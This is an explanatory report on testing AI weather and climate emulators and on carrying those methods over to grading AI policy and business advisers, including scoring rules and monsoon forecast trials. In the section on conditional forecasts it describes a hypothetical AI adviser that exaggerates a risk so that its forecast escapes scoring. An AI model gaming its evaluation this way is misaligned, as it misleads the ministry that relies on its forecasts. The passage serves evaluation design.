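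Hakim and Masanam chose their experiments subjectively and compared the results with textbook behaviour rather than with the same experiments in a physics-based model, so their evidence is good on the kind of response but weaker on its exact size. Learned physics can also be uneven, since the same model turns the wind correctly but gets the growth of tiny errors badly wrong. A model that responds realistically to a local low may still respond unrealistically to other changes, such as warmer oceans.

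### Obeying the laws at the wrong speed

Even a model that passes every conservation check may be wrong about how the weather changes. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, show this with a simple oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. In suitable units, its position q and momentum p follow

dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q,

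and its energy, ½(q² + p²), never changes. Suppose a model has learned these equations but runs them 10% too fast. Its energy is exactly right at every moment. But after five bounces it is half a bounce ahead, so it puts the weight at the top when the real one is at the bottom. A different model might keep perfect time while the bounces die away. It would pass a test of timing and fail the energy check.

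Evaluators can test only a few physical requirements, and many wrong systems satisfy all of them. A complete list would, in principle, leave only one possible system. Adding another valid law to a partial list rules out some of the wrong systems, but the ones that remain aren't necessarily close to the truth.

Lassen and colleagues therefore propose testing how situations develop. They studied the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the air circulation around the Arctic, at a height where its changes can influence the weather below for weeks. They took 772 dates, from 46 winters, when the index was close to neutral. They started with more than four million combinations of earlier conditions in ERA5, such as wave activity and background winds, and kept 672 that reliably indicated how the index would move next. They then checked whether the index moved the same way, on average, in forecasts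 by three AI models.

FengWu, a learned model from China, had the smallest ordinary errors in temperature and wind at every lead time, but Pangu-Weather followed the development of the circulation more closely. Six to ten days ahead, FengWu's average movement of the index was off by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for Pangu-Weather and 0.17 for GraphCast. When the index was about to fall sharply, FengWu's error was 0.33 and Pangu-Weather's was 0.15.

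These relationships are predictive but not necessarily causal. Some are based on summaries of up to 30 days of earlier weather, which the models never receive, so a model may fail for lack of information. Many of the dates also fall within Pangu-Weather's training period. The method needs hundreds of comparable past cases, which people with one-off, long-range questions don't have.

### Equivalents for an adviser on policy or business

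An AI system that advises a ministry or a company has no atmosphere to conserve, but some of its claims still have to add up. A company's cash at the end of the year equals its cash at the start plus receipts minus payments. A country's population changes only through births, deaths and migration. Economists have similar identities for whole economies, such as

(private saving − private investment) + government surplus = current-account balance.

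Suppose an adviser predicts that a reform will raise the government's surplus and private saving by 1% of national income each, while investment and the current account stay the same. By definition, the government's surplus plus private saving equals investment plus the current account balance. The predictions would raise the first total by 2% of national income and leave the second unchanged, so the ministry can tell on the day it gets the advice that at least one of them is wrong.

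Published statistics don't balance perfectly either, because statisticians measure each part separately and with errors. Evaluators could allow for this as Kasteleyn and colleagues allow for ERA5's imbalances, by checking whether the adviser's gap is larger than the usual gap in the data.

Resource limits provide a second kind of check. A plan to build 300,000 homes a year fails this check if the country has enough builders for only 200,000 and the plan includes no way to find more. Some limits hold for decades. Anyone who will be a 25-year-old nurse in 2040 was born by 2015, so planners can recruit from other countries or professions, but they can't increase the number of people born in that generation.

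If an evaluator knows how a change in the inputs should affect a model's output, she can make that change and check the result. Hakim and Masanam removed the water vapour in a weather model and checked that the hurricane died. An evaluator could tell an AI business adviser that the company has no cash and can't borrow, and check that it stops recommending a new factory. She could make a key material slightly more expensive, then much more expensive, and see whether the advice changes in a sensible direction and at a plausible point. She could also check that irrelevant changes have no effect. These tests work for advice about any date, but only when the evaluator already knows roughly what the right response is.

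Advice can also blur different outcomes together, as a weather model can. If a rival will either enter the market or stay out, an adviser that plans for the average of the two cases may recommend a medium-sized factory, which could be too large in one case and too small in the other. Asking for a separate plan for each case would reveal whether the adviser understands both.

Developers can build some of these rules in. An adviser that does its sums in a correctly built spreadsheet can't break an accounting identity. In a hybrid weather model, as Lassen and colleagues explain, the physical part guarantees a conservation law only if the learned part can't alter the conserved quantity. Likewise, the spreadsheet guarantees that revenue equals price times sales, but the language model still supplies the sales figure, which could be wrong.

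Much of what matters in policy and business follows no such law. Trust in a government isn't conserved, because it can disappear without going anywhere else. Pressure largely determines the large-scale wind, but no formula predicts how a rival will respond to a price cut or how a court will respond to a new rule. Causal claims in economics often hold in one country or decade and fail in another, and experts dispute many of them. An evaluator can't use accounting rules to tell which sales forecast is closer, because a company's accounts balance just as well with 1,000 sales of a new product as with 100,000.

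## Climate emulators tested outside their training range

An engineer who designs a storm drain today needs to know how heavy the rain will be in 2060. Climate projections are probably Earth science's closest equivalent to advice with long-delayed outcomes, because people act on them now and learn decades later whether they were right. Each projection describes the climate that would follow from a particular emissions path, and most of the paths that modellers consider will never happen.

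Modellers mainly want to know the forced response, the part of a change caused by an outside influence such as greenhouse gases rather than by the climate's own fluctuations. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that AI models probably can't learn forced responses from observations alone, because many of the relevant conditions haven't occurred yet and some never will. An emulator trained on past weather therefore has to extrapolate.

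### The AI Model Intercomparison Project

Climate modellers have compared their atmospheric models through shared experiments since 1989. The AI Model Intercomparison Project, or AIMIP, does the same for AI models. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, May 2026) describes its first phase. Six groups submitted eight models, trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere five times from October 1978 to the end of 2024, so the last ten years tested it outside its training period.

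The organisers gave every model the observed ocean temperatures and sea ice, so the models had to predict only how the atmosphere would respond. This is much easier than a real projection, which requires predicting the ocean too.

Some emulators can't yet run for that long. *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (Pallotta, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Google's NeuralGCM that predict rainfall. Three runs of one version stayed stable until the end of 2014, but no runs of the other did. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACE2, an emulator from the research institute Ai2, ran for 1,000 simulated years without drifting. The run used the same ocean temperatures every year, so it shows that ACE2 is stable but doesn't test whether ACE2 responds correctly to change.

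Most of the AIMIP models matched ERA5's average climate better than CM4, an American physics-based model. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn 2026) reports that the best ones halved the error in fields such as near-surface temperature. They also reproduced most of El Niño's effects on the atmosphere. However, CM4's developers hadn't tuned it to ERA5, the dataset used both to train the AI models and to judge them. An anonymous referee adds in *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"* that a single run of one physics-based model is not a benchmark for physics-based models in general.

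The organisers then asked for the same simulation with every part of the ocean surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer. Scientists don't expect the ocean to warm this evenly, but physics gives a fairly clear idea of what should happen if it did. The air over the ocean should warm by about as much as the water, and the land should warm more, partly because it is drier and evaporation cools it less. CM4 behaves this way, but the AI models gave widely differing results.

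| Model | Developer | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the oceans are warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Ai2 | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Too weak | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Too weak | Cools |
| ArchesWeather (two versions) | ArchesWeather | Closer to ERA5 | Warms, but no more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Closer to ERA5 | Warms more than the ocean |
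| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google | Closer to ERA5 | Warms more than the ocean |

The three models that warmed too little in the test decade also cooled the land. If three of the six rows had failed each test at random, the same three would fail both only one time in 20. This evidence is only suggestive, because anyone who searches a set of results for patterns has many chances to find one. Ordinary test data may still give some warning that a model will extrapolate badly, but they don't reveal every problem. The ArchesWeather models kept up with the warming of the test decade but missed the extra warming over land.

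There is some reason for caution about DLESyM's good result. Its training data ran to June 2016, which includes the first 18 months of the test decade. Its input also includes artificial ocean temperatures over land, interpolated from the nearest seas. The experiment warmed these too, so some of the model's land warming may come directly from them. But the treatment of land can't explain all the differences between models, because the ArchesWeather models, cBottle and MD-1.5 all filled the land with fixed values and still responded differently from one another.

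### Carbon dioxide as a clock

The AIMIP organisers didn't let the models use carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to nearly 400 in 2014. Each level therefore identifies a date. A model could learn that a very strong El Niño occurs at about 366 parts per million, because that was the level in 1998. It would then look accurate on the training years, as a language model does when it reproduces an outcome from its training data, but this association would be useless for later years.

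Using carbon dioxide as an input can cause errors even if the emulator memorises no dates. Suppose the ocean warmed by 1 degree, carbon dioxide rose by 100 parts per million and the land warmed by 1.5 degrees. One emulator learns to predict 1.5 degrees of land warming for each degree of ocean warming and ignores carbon dioxide. Another learns to predict 0.5 degrees for each degree of ocean warming, plus 1 degree for each 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If all three always rose in these proportions, both emulators fit the past perfectly. But if the ocean warms by 2 degrees while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first predicts 3 degrees of land warming and the second predicts 1.

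Watt-Meyer and colleagues found a problem of this kind in ACE2. They ran the model with the observed rise in ocean temperatures but kept carbon dioxide at its 1940 level of 307 parts per million. The stratosphere stopped cooling, which is correct because carbon dioxide causes that cooling directly. But much of the warming near the surface also disappeared, mainly over land at high latitudes, where warmer oceans and shrinking sea ice should have produced it anyway.

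ACE2 had followed the historical warming closely, but its AIMIP version, ACE2.1, didn't. Henn and colleagues think the likely reason is that ACE2.1 doesn't take carbon dioxide as an input. ACE2's earlier success therefore seems to have depended partly on a link that physics doesn't support. Leaving out carbon dioxide also doesn't fully remove the signal of its rise. A second referee, commenting on the journal's discussion page for *AIMIP Phase 1*, calls ocean temperatures a "back-door", since they also rose over the period.

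A model that can't take carbon dioxide as an input can't compare emissions policies. Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for AI climate models. The model must include influences such as greenhouse gases explicitly enough that a user can change one without changing the others, and developers must test the model on conditions outside its training data.

### Right about rain and wrong about land

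In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) ran earlier versions of ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM for ten simulated years with normal sea surface temperatures and ten with temperatures 2 degrees warmer. They compared the changes with those in AM4, the atmospheric part of CM4.

The models did surprisingly well on rain. In all of them, global rainfall increased by roughly 3% per degree of warming, as physics-based models predict. The heaviest tropical rain increased by 3.1% per degree in ACE2, 3.8% in NeuralGCM and 4.5% in cBottle, compared with 4.6% in AM4. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn this from today's weather, because warmer air holds more moisture and moister air produces more rain. But some errors cancel out in the totals. Over a warmer ocean, heavy rain should start only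 at higher levels of moisture. In some of the AI models this threshold rose too little, which produces too much rain. Rainfall in the moistest air also increased too little, which lowers the total.

The emulators had more trouble with temperature. ACE2 simulated warming over some land and cooling over other land. This version had carbon dioxide as an input, so the lack of that input can't be the only cause of the cooling in AIMIP. The hybrid model NeuralGCM simulated realistic warming over land but too little at the poles. In cBottle, the warmer planet absorbed more extra sunlight than it lost in extra heat, so its oceans would have kept warming without limit if they had been free to respond.

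When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of ocean, cBottle's energy balance responded stably. El Niño also warms part of the ocean, so the training data contain similar cases. An evaluator who tested only patch warming would have missed the fault. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) found that accuracy declined more gradually in 336 hybrid emulators. Its 1,008 tests used seasons and other conditions that differed from the training data, and errors generally grew as the difference increased.

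The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt reviewed the field for RealClimate in *AI and climate modeling update* (November 2026). He thinks emulators are succeeding at tasks such as tuning physics-based models and filling in extra scenarios, where modellers can check the result against the original model. He is much less impressed by how they respond to new conditions, because "they are learning correlations which they assume persist". For example, a weather emulator learns that tomorrow usually resembles today, so if the ocean suddenly warms, it may keep predicting yesterday's air temperatures. He thinks none of these emulators is a real climate model yet.

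Better training data may help. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a version of ACE2 trained on a physics-based model's simulations and tested at carbon dioxide levels that weren't in its training data. According to Zhang and Merlis, after training on several simulated climates, ACE2 produced the extra warming over land that had been missing. Schmidt reports workshop results suggesting that emulators might learn even more about cause and effect from simulations with nearly random changes in ocean temperature, because the inputs would no longer rise together.

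### Judging a projection with no observed truth

Zhang and Merlis judged the AI emulators against a physics-based model, since nobody has observed a world with uniformly warmer oceans. If an emulator's answer differs from the reference model's by d, and the reference is wrong by e, the emulator is wrong by d + e, so a perfect match shows only that both have the same error. The reference model's error is less of a concern for the extra warming of land, which theory explains and for which physics-based models give similar results, than for the way clouds reflect sunlight in a warmer climate, where those models differ widely. Physics-based models also share old simplified formulas, so their results may agree because they contain the same mistake.

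#### Using one model's future as the truth

Evaluators can score an emulator's predictions immediately by treating a simulation as if it were the real world. They train the emulator on a physics-based model's simulated past, then compare its predictions with the same model's simulated future. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for climate models that includes such tests. The tests use several physics-based models as the truth, because an emulator that always predicts moderate warming might do well on one of them by luck.

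This approach can also measure how much an observation improves a prediction, as a calculation in the same paper shows. The researchers treated the temperatures simulated by one physics-based model as the truth, then used a much simpler model to estimate the simulated warming by 2050. With data up to 2014, the estimates spanned almost a degree, because the data fit both a climate that is very sensitive to greenhouse gases but strongly cooled by air pollution, and a less sensitive climate with weaker cooling. Adding data from 2015–2025 cut the variance of the estimates by about half, which reduces the typical error by about 30%.

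Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore want developers to keep all observations after 2015 out of training. They use the warming since then to reject models, though a model that passes may still be wrong about 2050. They don't use it to rank models, because one observed number isn't enough to reliably identify the best of several plausible ones.

These tests can't detect an error that all the simulated worlds share. Suppose every physics-based model leaves out a process that will speed up warming after 2040. An emulator could predict every model's simulated future perfectly and still be wrong about the real one. Related models also make the test too easy, because the training data may include a near-copy of the model that serves as the truth. To address this, *GCMagicc v1* (2026) sorts 32 models into 13 families and leaves out a whole family at a time. It notes that this measures how well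 the emulator handles an unfamiliar model family, not how well it would predict a real world unlike its training data.

#### Agreement between models

If independent models give similar answers, an evaluator may feel more confident in them. But suppose eight models share an error that is typically 1 degree, and each also has an error of its own that is typically 0.5 degrees. Their answers will differ by only about 0.5 degrees from their average, while the average itself will typically be wrong by

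√(1² + 0.5²/8) ≈ 1.02 degrees.

Adding more models would bring this down to 1 degree at best.

AIMIP's models all learned from ERA5, which is an obvious source of shared error. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with five physics-based models. The researchers removed each model's long-term average and measured how much the models still differed in monthly temperature over land. The variance was 0.73 squared degrees for the AI models and 2.18 for the physics-based ones. The researchers think the AI models agree mainly because they all learned the same seasonal cycle. With oceans 2 degrees warmer, the AI models' variance roughly doubled to 1.42, although the estimate is uncertain (0.78 to 1.70).

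Models can disagree too much. Compared with ERA5, the AI models' range of monthly temperatures was somewhat too narrow, but the physics-based models' range was too wide by a larger margin. Still, the AI models' disagreement over warmer oceans was useful because it showed that at least some of them were wrong.

Ancient climates provide evidence that doesn't come from the models. Watson-Parris and colleagues also propose testing models on the climates of 127,000, 21,000 and 6,000 years ago, for which scientists have indirect records. They cite some evidence that models with very high or very low sensitivity to carbon dioxide fail such tests. Schmidt says emulators can't yet simulate periods such as the last ice age.

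### How old projections turned out

Some climate projections are now old enough to check against observations. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each with observed temperatures from its publication to 2017, or to an earlier year if the projection ended sooner. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool.

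A projection can fail because its model is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its makers assumed. To separate the two, the researchers also compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. For both the projection and the observations, they calculated

3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing,

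where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a set of projections James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Their Scenario B, which they called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the warming by about 54%. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, largely because it overestimated methane and industrial gases called halocarbons. Correcting for this leaves an overestimate of roughly 1.54/1.27 − 1 = 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

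The table gives skill scores for some of the projections, with "no change in temperature" as the reference forecast.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

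Mitchell's projection was nearly perfect because two errors largely cancelled. Like several other projections from the 1970s, it left out the delay in warming caused by the ocean absorbing heat, so it predicted too much warming per unit of forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low. Allowing for forcing therefore made some projections look better and others worse, and the average skill stayed the same.

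The correction assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which doesn't hold if forcing changes abruptly. Scenario C, in which forcing stopped growing after 2000, failed the second comparison, although the same model passed with Scenarios A and B. "Consistent" means only that the 95% range for the difference included zero. The 17 projections are also far from independent, because they all concern the warming of one planet over overlapping years.

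Even so, the results are good evidence that physics-based models had the main causes of global warming right. Several of the projections were made when people thought the world had been cooling, so the modelers couldn't simply have extended a warming trend. The results aren't evidence about rainfall or particular regions, which the study didn't evaluate, or about emulators that learned from data instead of physical equations.

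### Grading conditional advice

A client can separate the same two kinds of error in an AI system's advice if she records the system's assumptions and keeps a working copy of it. Suppose an AI system tells a ministry in 2026 that a subsidy will lead people to install 500,000 heat pumps by 2036, assuming that gas prices double. Gas prices stay flat, and people install 300,000. The ministry then gives the old system the actual gas prices, and it predicts 320,000. The wrong gas price therefore accounts for 180,000 of the 200,000 error, and the system's model of how people respond accounts for the other 20,000.

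The same test can expose a lucky forecast. If the adviser had originally predicted 300,000, but only 150,000 when given the actual gas prices, its original forecast would have been good because two errors cancelled, as Mitchell's did.

Hausfather and colleagues had to use published figures, but a ministry with a stored copy of its AI adviser could rerun it. The ministry would have to make sure the new inputs, such as articles about gas prices, don't reveal how many heat pumps people bought. If the adviser is available only through a company's website, the ministry would also need to arrange in advance to get a copy.

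Whether to excuse the adviser for the wrong gas price depends on who chose it. Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers can't be expected to predict emissions, and that argument is fair when a client asks what would happen under a given scenario. But if the adviser chose the gas price and called it likely, the ministry relied on that judgement too and should grade it separately.

The rerun also can't show how many heat pumps people would have bought without the subsidy. An adviser may have learned from countries that introduced subsidies only when gas prices were rising. It may then attribute the effect of the prices to the subsidy, as ACE2 attributed the effect of warmer oceans to carbon dioxide. The ministry can check for this in 2026 by asking for one prediction with only the subsidy changed and another with only the gas price changed. It can then compare each prediction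 with evidence from places where only that factor changed. If there are no such places, the adviser is extrapolating, even if it fits past data well.

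## From accurate forecasts to useful advice

An adviser with accurate forecasts can still give bad advice if it misjudges what its client stands to gain or lose. Meteorologists study the step from forecast to decision with the cost–loss model. ECMWF researchers began using it in the late 1990s, according to the centre's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*. Ensembles were still new, and many users found the scores hard to understand and didn't know how to base a decision on a range of possible outcomes.

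### The cost–loss model

Suppose a road crew can grit a road at a cost of C. If it doesn't and ice forms, accidents cause a loss of L. Gritting prevents the whole loss. If the chance of ice is p, gritting costs C for certain, while leaving the road alone costs pL on average. The crew should therefore grit when

p > C/L.

With a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 10%. To make a yes-or-no decision, the crew needs only to compare the probability with its own threshold, despite a common belief, mentioned by Richardson in *Predictability and economic value*, that probabilities have no place in such decisions.

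Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, used this model to measure what a forecast is worth. Relative economic value is the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect).

Each E is an average expense. For E_base, the user knows only the base rate and either always or never protects, whichever is cheaper.

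Suppose ice forms on 5% of nights, and the crew grits whenever it gets a warning. The warnings have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Night | Share of nights | Expense | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, with a warning | 4% | 10 | 0.4 |
| Ice, no warning | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| No ice, with a warning | 4.75% | 10 | 0.475 |
| No ice, no warning | 90.25% | 0 | 0 |

The average expense is 1.875 a night. Without a forecast, the crew would do best never to grit, and its average expense would be 5. With a perfect forecast, it would grit only on icy nights and spend an average of 0.5. The value of the warnings is therefore (5 − 1.875)/(5 − 0.5) = 0.69.

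### Two users, two rankings

A second system, B, has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1%. A second user, a haulage firm, can cancel its night deliveries for 50 to avoid a loss of 100, so its threshold is 50%. The table gives the value of each system to each user.

| Warning system | Road crew | Haulage firm |
|---|---|---|
| A (hit rate 80%, false alarm rate 5%) | 0.69 | −0.15 |
| B (hit rate 50%, false alarm rate 1%) | 0.48 | 0.31 |

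The crew should choose A and the firm should choose B. The firm would do better with no forecast than with A, because A would lead it to cancel too many deliveries unnecessarily. ECMWF explains that, for a given event and forecast system, the value depends only on the user's ratio of cost to loss. The value is highest for users whose ratio equals the base rate, and for them it equals the Peirce skill score, which is 0.75 for A. A good Peirce score therefore means that some users would benefit, but not necessarily all. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* describes users who couldn't benefit from a single model run even if forecasters converted it into probabilities.

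One probability forecast could serve both the crew and the firm. Suppose A and B are the same system with different warning thresholds, lower for A and higher for B. Ice forms on 72% of nights when both warn, 28% of nights when only A warns, and 1% of nights when neither does. If the forecaster publishes those three probabilities, the crew will grit at 28% and 72%, and the firm will cancel only at 72%.

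The model also gives the Brier score a practical meaning. Imagine many users with the same possible loss, whose cost–loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they all act on a forecast of p, their average expense exceeds that of users with a perfect forecast by

½(p − x)² × L,

where x is the outcome, 1 or 0 as before. The Brier score is thus proportional to the avoidable expense of this imaginary group. A real client has one ratio, or a few. A town whose flood defences are cheap compared with flood damage cares a lot about the difference between 1% and 5%, and hardly at all about the difference between 60% and 90%.

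### Separating the forecast from the recommendation

Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a town spend 10 million on a flood barrier, because a flood in the next ten years would do 100 million of damage. Ten years pass without a flood. The advice was good if the chance of a flood was 20%, even though the barrier would probably never be needed, and bad if the chance was 2%. The outcome is the same in both cases, and you can't tell from the recommendation which probability the adviser had in mind, because it would recommend building whether it thought the chance was 12% or 90%.

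Advisers can also give different recommendations when they agree on the chance of a flood. An adviser that expects only 40 million of damage has a threshold of 25%, so it recommends against the barrier when the chance is 20%. An evaluator who grades only the recommendations can't tell whether advisers differ in their forecasts or in how much damage they expect.

When a crew decides whether to grit a road against ice, an evaluator can work out what the other choice would have cost, because gritting doesn't change the weather. For most business and policy advice, the result of the other choice stays unknown.

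An adviser should therefore record, with each recommendation, the options it considered, the probability of each important outcome under each option, and the costs and losses it assumed. An evaluator can then grade the probabilities with the usual scores and compare the assumed costs with the actual bills. The client can use the record immediately, by replacing the adviser's assumptions with her own and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Some of the assumed losses are value judgements that no outcome can settle, such as how much a town should care about losing its original medieval market hall in a flood, apart from the cost of rebuilding it.

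A language model might give numbers that had little to do with its recommendation. The evaluator can test for this by checking whether the recommendation follows from the numbers and whether it changes when she changes the costs.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) proves that a farmer who understands a well-calibrated probability does at least as well on average as one who gets only a yes-or-no message based on it. The forecaster doesn't know each farmer's savings, land or irrigation, and a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start may be too risky for a family that lives off its crops but acceptable for one with a salary. But people don't always understand probabilities, so the researchers tested their wording on groups of farmers.

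### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

#### A trial in 250 villages

Many Indian farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will begin. Harvests are usually better when it begins early. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a forecast helps. In 2022 they randomly divided 250 villages in the state of Telangana into 100 that were offered a forecast, 100 that weren't, and 50 that were offered insurance against a late monsoon instead. The forecast came from a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and was available about 40 days before the rains.

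The researchers measured beliefs by asking each farmer to distribute ten beans among two-week periods in which the monsoon might start. The forecast correctly predicted an average start date. Beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the actual date than those in the control villages (p = 0.031).

Farmers who had expected early rains now had reason to invest less, and those who had expected late rains had reason to invest more. The table compares each group with farmers in the control villages who started with similar beliefs.

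| Farmers who had expected | Land cultivated | Spending on seeds, labour, etc. | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | −22% | −9% | −$401 |
| An average monsoon | −3% | −4% | −$119 |
| A late monsoon | +21% | +31% | −$65 |

The first and last groups differed significantly in land (p = 0.001) and spending (p = 0.019), but not in profit (p = 0.40). Across all farmers, the changes in investment roughly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at the average could have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

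Profits were hard to interpret partly because floods hit the area in July. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected a late monsoon harvested 57% more than their counterparts in the control villages (p = 0.019). The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Food consumption per person rose by 7% across all the forecast villages (p = 0.040), and a combined index of economic well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048).

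This is good evidence that farmers act on a forecast they trust, and some evidence that they benefit. However, the trial covered about 1,200 households but tested only one forecast, which was right. In hindcasts, the method came within a week of the true date in 37 of 50 years. In a year like the other 13, farmers might have changed their plans in the wrong direction. A correct forecast of a very late monsoon, though, might have helped them more than a forecast of an average one. Researchers would need to repeat the trial over many years to learn the average value of the service.

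Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's harvest generally can't show whether a forecast was worth having. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seeds with lower average yields. If the rains are good, she gets a smaller harvest, but she was still right to protect herself against drought. Aitken and colleagues suggest measuring whether farmers change their decisions, which is easier to detect than a change in profit. This works only if farmers understand how reliable the forecast is, since someone who trusts a worthless forecast will change her plans too.

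#### Forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken and colleagues produced the forecasts by combining two AI weather models, NeuralGCM and the European Centre's AIFS, with a statistical model of what farmers could already work out for themselves.

That statistical model is also a hard reference forecast to beat. In one area of central India, past start dates alone imply a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who can see on 26 June that it hasn't begun should put the chance at 42%. Comparing a system with the 9% forecast would exaggerate what the system adds. Beyond a week ahead, the AI models on their own didn't meet the researchers' standard of improving on what farmers already knew. The combined system did. Its Brier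 score was about 15% better than the reference forecast's at one week ahead, with smaller gains up to four weeks ahead. Those figures come from tests on 2000–2024, most of which was also in the AI models' training data. The gains were smaller in tests on 1965–1978.

In the unusual 2025 season, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, report that forecasts started on 20 May by both AI models had predicted the stall. The combined system's Brier score that year was about 20% better than that of a forecast based only on past dates. The researchers archived the system's forecasts publicly as they made them, so nobody could revise them afterwards.

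In 7 of the 28 areas covered, the rains that matter to farmers had started before the ministry sent any forecast, so the forecasts there had no value for planting. The researchers left those areas out of the accuracy figures, which is reasonable for assessing the model but means the figures don't reflect the late forecasts.

It is less clear how much the farmers gained. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes an experiment in the state of Odisha, where farmers in 57 randomly chosen administrative blocks got voice calls as well as text messages, and farmers in 61 others got only texts. PxD surveyed 2,058 of the farmers about their planting and harvests. PxD lists the experiment as completed but gives no results. Even good results would mainly show the benefit of adding voice calls, because both groups got the forecast. Meanwhile, India's weather service has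 launched its own AI monsoon model, as Mukherjee reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026).

### When advice changes the outcome

Many decisions affect the event that the adviser predicted, unlike a farmer's planting decision, which doesn't affect when the monsoon starts. Suppose an adviser tells a health ministry that hospitals have an 80% chance of running out of beds this winter. The ministry adds beds, which cuts the chance to 10%, and there is no shortage. The warning now looks false because the ministry heeded it. Its Brier score is 0.64, which is worse than the 0.01 of a rival who carelessly said 10%.

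Predictions can also cause the outcome they predict. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

Proper scoring rules can stop rewarding honesty when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the forecaster announces 0%, and every 10 percentage points she adds to her forecast raises the real chance by 9 points.

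| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Only the 50% forecast matches the chance that results from announcing it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. Yet it has the worst expected score of any announcement. A forecaster who cares only about her score would have no preference between reassuring depositors and ruining the bank.

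Retraining doesn't solve the problem. If a developer kept updating the forecast to match the failure rate of many such banks, the forecast would rise from 0% to 5%, then to 9.5%, and eventually approach 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable point when outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the scoring formula is well behaved. But a stable forecast can be accurate and still do a lot of harm. In this example, about half the banks would fail, compared with 5% when the forecast was 0%.

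#### Conditional forecasts

The simplest remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each action. The adviser could forecast an 80% chance of a bed shortage if the ministry does nothing and a 10% chance if it adds beds. The evaluator then grades only the forecast for the action the ministry takes.

An adviser who wants a good score can exploit this. Suppose it believes that the chance of a shortage is 50% without new beds and 10% with them. Its expected Brier score is 0.25 if the ministry does nothing and 0.09 if the ministry adds beds. It can therefore improve its expected score by claiming that the risk without new beds is 90%, because the ministry will then add beds and nobody will score the exaggerated forecast.

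In theory, the ministry can remove this incentive by choosing partly at random. It might follow the advice with 90% probability and do the opposite with 10% probability, then divide each score by the probability of the action taken. The expected total is then the sum of the scores for both forecasts, whatever the adviser says, so the adviser does best by making both forecasts honestly. But the ministry would have to do what it thinks is wrong one time in ten, which may be acceptable when choosing between two versions of a reminder letter but would be indefensible when people could die for lack of a bed.

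#### Randomised advice

Evaluators can instead randomise who gets the advice, as Burlig and colleagues did with villages. This measures the effect of the advice as people use it, including any mistakes they make in following it. It requires many similar clients who don't affect one another much. A central bank, for example, can't set one interest rate for half its economy and another for the rest. The effects of a large programme can also differ from those in a small trial. If 100 villages plant more cotton, the price hardly changes, but if millions of farmers do, it may fall.

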